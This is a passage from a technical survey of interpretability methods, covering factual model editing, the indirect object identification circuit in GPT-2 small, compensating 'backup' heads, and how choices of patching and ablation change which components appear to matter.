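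Whether an edit spreads to related answers may depend on how the model retrieves facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model whose memory is made of separate experts. One expert carries 93% to 98% of the weight when the model reads a given fact, and intervening on a different expert leaves recall intact. The model uses the same expert when the fact is the second step of a two-step question, so an edit there can change both the direct answer and the two-step answer. An ordinary transformer is not guaranteed to retrieve the fact from the same place in both cases.

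An edit can also change facts it should leave alone. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three independent circles. Each fact stated which entity lay one to four places from another in either direction. The model's activations formed matching rings, and it could answer questions it had not seen in training.

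Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to move an entity's neighbour by a chosen number of places in one circle. They measured the distortion of the activations by comparing D, the table of distances between all pairs of entities, before and after:

distortion = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

The next table gives the damage in a circle that the edit was supposed to preserve.

| Places moved | Distortion | Change in accuracy on known facts |
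|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 points |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 points |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 points |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 points |

The edit changed only one layer's weights, yet it damaged the protected circle about as badly as the edited one. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion closely predicted the drop in accuracy (r² = 0.905).

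A two-layer model has little capacity to store facts separately, so larger models may not suffer losses this large. Nishi and colleagues found a smaller loss in Llama 3 8B after using MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. As the distance between the false month and the true one increased from one place to three, the ring that the months form in the model's representations became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They suggest that the field may need to rethink locating a fact and then editing it there.

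### Letting the edited model finish its answer

Editing also looks more successful in standard tests than it does in use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering benchmarks, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. The usual tests supply the correct token after each prediction, even if the model predicted a different one (teacher forcing), and cut the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues instead let the model write until it stopped and had another language model judge the result.

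The table gives success rates for Llama-2-7b-chat. The first two columns of figures are for single edits. The last is for 1,000 edits in a row, on questions that all three tested models had failed.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
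| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual test. Many edited models gave the right answer but then kept writing and made it wrong. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In Llama-3-8b, with an instruction in the prompt, ROME's success rate was 78.3% when the tester cut the answer at the right length and 55.6% when the model ended the answer itself.

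ROME still worked in most of these single edits, but the study leaves much less reason to treat that success as a sign that the method had found the right place. Fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME in Llama-2, about equally well in Mistral-7b and worse in Llama-3-8b, where ROME reached 69.1% and fine-tuning 56.0%. Performance collapsed after 1,000 edits partly because the edits were made one at a time. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but no method tested in batches reached 30%.

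### Locating the lookup instead of the answer

Niu and colleagues agreed with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but disputed their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues expected this understanding to help once researchers looked beyond the MLP layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the best evidence that localization can improve editing in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, although the components they chose to edit were still MLPs.

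Guo and colleagues distinguish the stage at which a model looks up a fact from the later stage at which it extracts the answer and puts it in the required form. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final output, so they expected it to favour extraction. If an edit disables only the extraction stage, the old fact remains in the model, and another kind of question may still bring it out.

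To find the lookup stage for a set of facts about athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching there. They first found the components that directly raise the score of the right answer, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen components and, for comparison, the same number of parameters selected by causal tracing or at random.

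The experiments covered Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8b. In one task, Guo and colleagues edited the models to assign new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, then tested them with multiple-choice questions, a format the training had not used. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to this format more often than edits guided by other localization methods, by more than 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

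A second test measured whether the old facts were still in the model. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the places found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still decode almost all the original sports from the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing. This result is less independent, because probes had also been used to help choose the lookup layers.

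The advantage did not hold for every task. When the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf, most ways of choosing components did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the task with selected athletes, because the other tasks made relearning either too easy or too hard for every method.

Guo and colleagues also confirmed part of the case against causal tracing. Edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Their results therefore contradict only the broader claim that localization is useless for editing. The two groups also judged success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly measured how strongly a new answer replaced the old one, which an edit can achieve without removing the old fact, whereas an edit scores worse on the relearning test if the old fact is still in the model. Guo and colleagues chose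 components for groups of facts, so it remains untested whether their method could pick the best layer for a single fact.

Most of this evidence concerns statements with a subject, a relation and an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers favour such facts because they are easy to edit and score, and that other kinds of learning may follow different patterns. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tests one other kind, using human corrections to the actions of language-model agents as training data. For a Qwen model, the localized version trained 3.3 million parameters in the layers that interventions had identified, while the comparison trained 15 million across all layers. Results were mixed across five model families, and the paper calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage". It also proposes two rules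 for predicting when localization will help, one of them based on the depth at which the causal effect peaks, but both failed on models outside the families used to form them.

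## The indirect object identification circuit and the problem of backup components

Causal tracing was meant to find where a model stores a fact, whereas a proposed circuit specifies which components take part in a task, what each one does and how they connect. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification. When they removed the three heads that contributed most directly to the answer, the model performed almost as well as before because other heads compensated. An ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant. Later studies found similar compensation in other models.

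### A sentence with two names

In this task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

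A simple rule solves the task: find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements this rule.

The researchers wrote matching sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They knocked out heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over these sentences. The averages were computed separately for each template and were meant to keep information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice.

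### Path patching

An ordinary patch to one head measures its effect by every route at once. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test a single connection, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, with the sender's activation taken from the three-name sentence and every other head held at its original activation. Record what the receiver would now take in.
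3. Run it on the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through a third head. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and also causes head B to add 1. An ordinary patch that removes A's information lowers the logit difference by 3. Path patching lowers it by 2 from A to the logits and by 1 from A to B. The MLP layers are not held fixed in step 2, so a "direct" connection can still pass through them.

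The receiver can also be just the query, key or value input of a head. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. Path patching can therefore show whether an earlier head affects where a later one attends or what it copies.

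### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for heads that affected the ones they had just found.

| Step | Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name movers | 3 | Attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise that name's score |
| 1 | Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
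| 2 | S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| 3 | Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| 3 | Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| 4 | Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| 5 | Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

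The researchers checked that the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers suggest that the negative name movers may hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes.

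The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) affect the name movers' queries. They could signal either the repeated name or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the four heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both differed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
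| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed (points to Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0. Position matters more than the name. The heads mostly pass on the position where "John" first appeared, which they receive from the duplicate token and induction heads.

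The researchers also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

The account covers only attention heads and leaves the MLP layers intact. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

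### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the circuit, which they run by knocking out every head outside it. K is a set of heads in the circuit, and *v* is a head in the circuit but not in K.

faithfulness gap = | F(M) − F(C) |

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

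minimality score of *v* = | F(C without K) − F(C without K and *v*) |

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. But a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model M contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself. A researcher who takes one of them as C can expose the omission by removing all of its components from both C and M. Nothing remains of C, but M still answers correctly through the other circuit.

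A complete circuit should therefore have a low incompleteness score for every choice of K. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices, so the researchers tested random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built one head at a time to maximize the score. Random sets and whole groups gave low scores, but the circuit failed the hardest test because the third method found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

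A head passes the minimality test if removing it matters for at least one choice of K, the set of other heads already removed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but the weakest heads only just passed. For example, with the name movers and negative name movers already removed, removing one backup head lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is lenient because the researcher can choose the most favourable K for each head.

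A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, it was better than the full 26-head circuit, but it was clearly less complete in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. The full circuit has since become a common benchmark for automated methods of finding circuits.

### Heads that take over

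Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers to check that they had not missed any other name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, other heads now contributed directly to the answer, and they selected eight whose effects exceeded 2%. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), now raised the right name's score.

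The researchers suspected that training with dropout had led GPT-2 to develop backup components. *The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout, and found compensation there too. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may contribute to it in GPT-2.

*The Hydra Effect* ablated whole layers by resampling on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit once every later layer has responded. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on its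 output.

When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

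### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the same thing happens when a researcher ablates single heads on general text. They studied GPT-2, Llama-7B and several models from the Pythia family, and defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

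Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair occurred even where no later head or MLP layer could respond. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. This step is part of layer normalization. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream and gives a smaller factor S′, which magnifies everything that remains:

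new logit = (old logit + change in direct effect) × S/S′

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because it depends on capping extreme values at 0% and 100%. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, rescaling counteracted the ablation 100% of the time under zero ablation and 91% of the time under resample ablation, so they advise against zero ablation.

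Individual MLP neurons also contributed by suppressing the correct token less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so there is no fixed set of repair neurons to remove along with the head.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether the backup name movers are backups. On general text, these heads sometimes move names while the model is intact. They also begin to do so in the indirect object task when they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. One explanation is that several heads can move names, and the first to do so also removes the signal that a name still needs to be moved. Later heads would then take over after an ablation even though they did not develop as backups. This explanation does not cover every head.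 For example, the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous token heads.

Compensation makes an ablation understate what a component contributes in the intact model. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. This correctly measures how much the model loses without the head, but understates how much the head itself adds. Rushing and Nanda think researchers can usually still find the main parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and compensation is rarely complete. Researchers are more likely to misjudge components near the threshold for inclusion, especially if the model compensates for some more than others.

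### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers had discussed these problems long before they arose in neural network research. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. This fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes is enough to produce it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. The two-unit network whose output is the maximum of its units has the same structure.

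Backup heads are closer to what philosophers call preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's can hit it. Mueller argues that preemption is easier to detect, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see whether others become important. But the researcher has to find the first component, and an ordinary ablation would miss it if the backup compensated completely. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using path patching to the logits, which holds the other heads fixed so that later heads cannot compensate when a name mover is patched.

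When several components are active at once and each is enough to produce the same output, a researcher doesn't know which ones to remove together. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar things usually add to one another's effects, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

A second problem is that when B depends causally on A, and C on B, C may not depend on A. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In such a chain, C does depend on A if A can produce every possible value of B and affects C only through B. The second condition rarely holds when B is a single head, because the residual stream carries information around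 it.

An arrow in a circuit diagram therefore supports only a claim about the two components it joins. Testing every component by its effect on the final answer can also miss dependencies between components. An earlier study found a feature in Pythia 70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its circuit did not show how the feature arose. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on the feature's own activation, and found a chain that runs from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences. Keeping every such local dependence would make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping some and using more varied data to filter out those that matter only for a few inputs.

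### Interaction terms in the indirect effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated how much of each head's indirect effect in this task comes from interactions with the rest of the model. Let Y be the logit difference. A researcher can measure a head in two directions:

drop = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the head corrupted)

gain = Y(corrupted run with the head restored) − Y(corrupted run)

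The difference between them is the interaction:

drop = gain + interaction

They call the drop the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the gain the pure indirect effect (PIE), and they write NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is the interaction. (Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the pure one.) The interaction is zero if the head has the same effect whether the rest of the model processes the clean or the corrupted sentence. It is negative if the head matters less in the clean run, as happens when other components can perform the same function, and positive if the head has its effect only with the rest of the clean run.

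They measured the effects of restoring and corrupting each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences, using three-name sentences for the corrupted runs. Restoring name mover 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop, because the interaction was −2.281. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by the effect of restoring them, but between 15th and 128th by the effect of corrupting them.

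Ranking heads by gain also misses part of the circuit, but a different part. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all ranked in the top 26 by drop, but restoring any one of them in a corrupted run had almost no effect. The three-name sentence contains no repeated name, and these heads contribute only when other heads are also processing one.

Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they contribute all along and do not compensate for their loss. Other heads did change when the name movers were removed. The effect of head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24. The largest reported change was in the negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to +0.27, which suggests that much of the compensation comes from a head that stops opposing the right answer.

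For two groups of heads, A and B, the corresponding equation is:

drop from both = drop from A + drop from B + interaction between A and B

Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone, because the interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The heads outside the circuit therefore help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

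The 1.44 figure is also a faithfulness gap, since it measures how much the model loses when only the circuit is intact. It is about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues took replacement activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and replaced each head's output at every position.

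## How the choice of patch changes the result

The two faithfulness gaps for the same 26 heads, 0.46 and 1.44, came from tests with different replacement values and positions. In every patching experiment, the researcher chooses how to corrupt the input, which run to copy activations from, how many layers to patch at once and how to score the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices systematically and found that doing so can change which components appear to matter.

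### Noise or a different word

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. They either added noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done in causal tracing, or used token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of equal length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, near the early site that causal tracing had found, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

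Replacement sometimes gives a sharper result than noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as adding noise did. In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When the effect was scored by probability, noise identified seven helpful attention heads and replacement identified three, with only two in common.

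Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they looked for signs of this in the indirect object circuit. On clean sentences, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads switched to it. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. We would also expect this from heads that simply lack the answer, so a second test is better evidence. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise, so noise had apparently damaged something besides the signal those heads carry.

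The choice of word to corrupt also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three name movers with almost every combination of method and score, but never the S-inhibition heads. Changing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, which is the information the S-inhibition heads pass on, while changing the other two words changes which names the name movers can copy. They recommend using token replacement wherever a matching word exists, and trying several words.

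### Probability or logit difference

A patch from the clean run into the corrupted run can be scored in two common ways, where P is the probability of the right answer and LD the logit difference:

probability effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

logit difference effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to logits, while probabilities depend on logits exponentially. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −6, the right answer's probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. If it starts at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. The same contribution changes the probability about 30 times as much in the second case.

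Probability can also hide components that oppose the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a head that lowered the probability had to lower it by at least 2.7 points to count. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, so they missed it using probability but found it using the logit difference.

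The choice of score also affects which tokens appear most important for factual recall. With token replacement, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger summed effects when measured by logit difference. The last token's prominence in causal tracing is therefore partly due to the use of probability.

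The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like a partial recovery. The corrupted model usually prefers the wrong answer, and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately. A third score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with those in the clean run. It detects both helpful and harmful components, but also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

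### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at once because restoring single layers had little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of such joint patches with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, as in the original experiment, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

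The exponential relation between logits and probability could explain part of this excess, but joint patches also typically gave a peak at least 20% higher with other scores and corruption methods. The layers may together complete a computation that none can complete alone. Restoring several at once also prevents corrupted information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and interpreting the result of a joint patch as a fact about the whole group.

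### The direction of the patch

All these experiments copied clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests sufficiency rather than necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a successful restoration identifies a cross-section of a circuit, a set of places through which all the needed information passes, but not necessarily the whole circuit.

In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a later unit depends on a head. A researcher can restore the answer in a corrupted run by repairing only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the unit, because the repaired head then sends the right information to the unit. In the reverse experiment, the researcher starts with a clean run and corrupts every connection outside the proposed circuit. The model still gives the answer only if three connections stay clean, including the one from the head to the unit.

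Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with small changes to the prompt, which help a researcher work out what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to represent and corrupting all the components outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it on those prompts.

### Different scores for one circuit

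*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller and two colleagues, compares the methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices. Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit raised the score to a median well above 100%. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating every token position instead of only those the circuit didn't specify. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had resampled at every position, so their larger gap was to be expected.

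The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores by averaging the percentages. They also found large differences between individual prompts, so a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on many examples.

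Some of these differences arise because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out.

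Zero ablation can test whether a circuit determines that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing activations with their average over sentences about names tests only whether the circuit picks the right name. A faithfulness score is therefore well defined only if the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed choosing the constant that does the least damage. For a component A and a model M, they replace the component's activation with:

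a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ loss( M(x with A set to a), M(x) ) ]

The loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Li and Janson find a\* by gradient descent.

They argue that an ablation can do harm because it deletes information about the input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a unit is 0 or 10 equally often and the output equals the unit. Setting the unit to its mean, 5, gives a squared error of 25 every time. Resampling gives the right value half the time and a squared error of 100 the other half, for an average of 50. Neither replacement contains information about the input, so the additional 25 from resampling comes from spoofing. The mean is the best constant here, but in the earlier example, where the output is the square of a unit that is −1 or +1,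 either of those values is the best constant and the mean is worse than both.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than a\*. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses from its possible values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

Li and Janson tested the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the table compares the damage from optimal ablation with that from other methods. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from patches that used the same sentence with different names.

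| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with matched-sentence patches |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, spoofing causes most of the damage from the usual ablations. The circuit Wang and colleagues built by hand also looks better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Under other ablations, a search could find smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than theirs.

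Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. Li and Janson describe this as more precise localization. But they trained the constant to make restoration succeed, and nobody knows the true locations, so the sharper peak may not be more accurate.

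A later comparison favoured matched prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored circuits of many sizes by how far their faithfulness was from 1. With one fast search method, circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.03 when the search used matched prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also used matched prompts. They also trained the constants for optimal ablation separately from the circuit to save computation, whereas Li and Janson recommend training them together. The result shows that circuits score worse when the search and the test use different ablations, but it does not settle which replacement is best.

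### Activations the network never produces

Mueller and colleagues favour matched prompts partly because each component then takes a value it would have on some input. But natural values can still form an unnatural combination, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

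Grant and colleagues then measured how far altered activations were from natural ones for three methods: adding the difference between two group averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods.

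Some departures have no effect on the computation in question. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The activation may be unlike any natural one, but the result of the multiplication is the same. Other departures bring unused parts of the network into play. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units, and its answer is A if any unit is active and B otherwise:

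u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
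| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch works both times, but for the first B it works only through u₃, which is never active on natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the patch had confirmed how the network normally recognises A. Patches to learned subspaces can activate dormant pathways in a similar way. A patch can also appear to work until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others where C would not normally appear.

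As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the directions to swap. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty reduced this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

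The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and a smaller departure can still activate a dormant pathway. An average of natural activations may not be natural either. In the example above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero, so the network outputs B.

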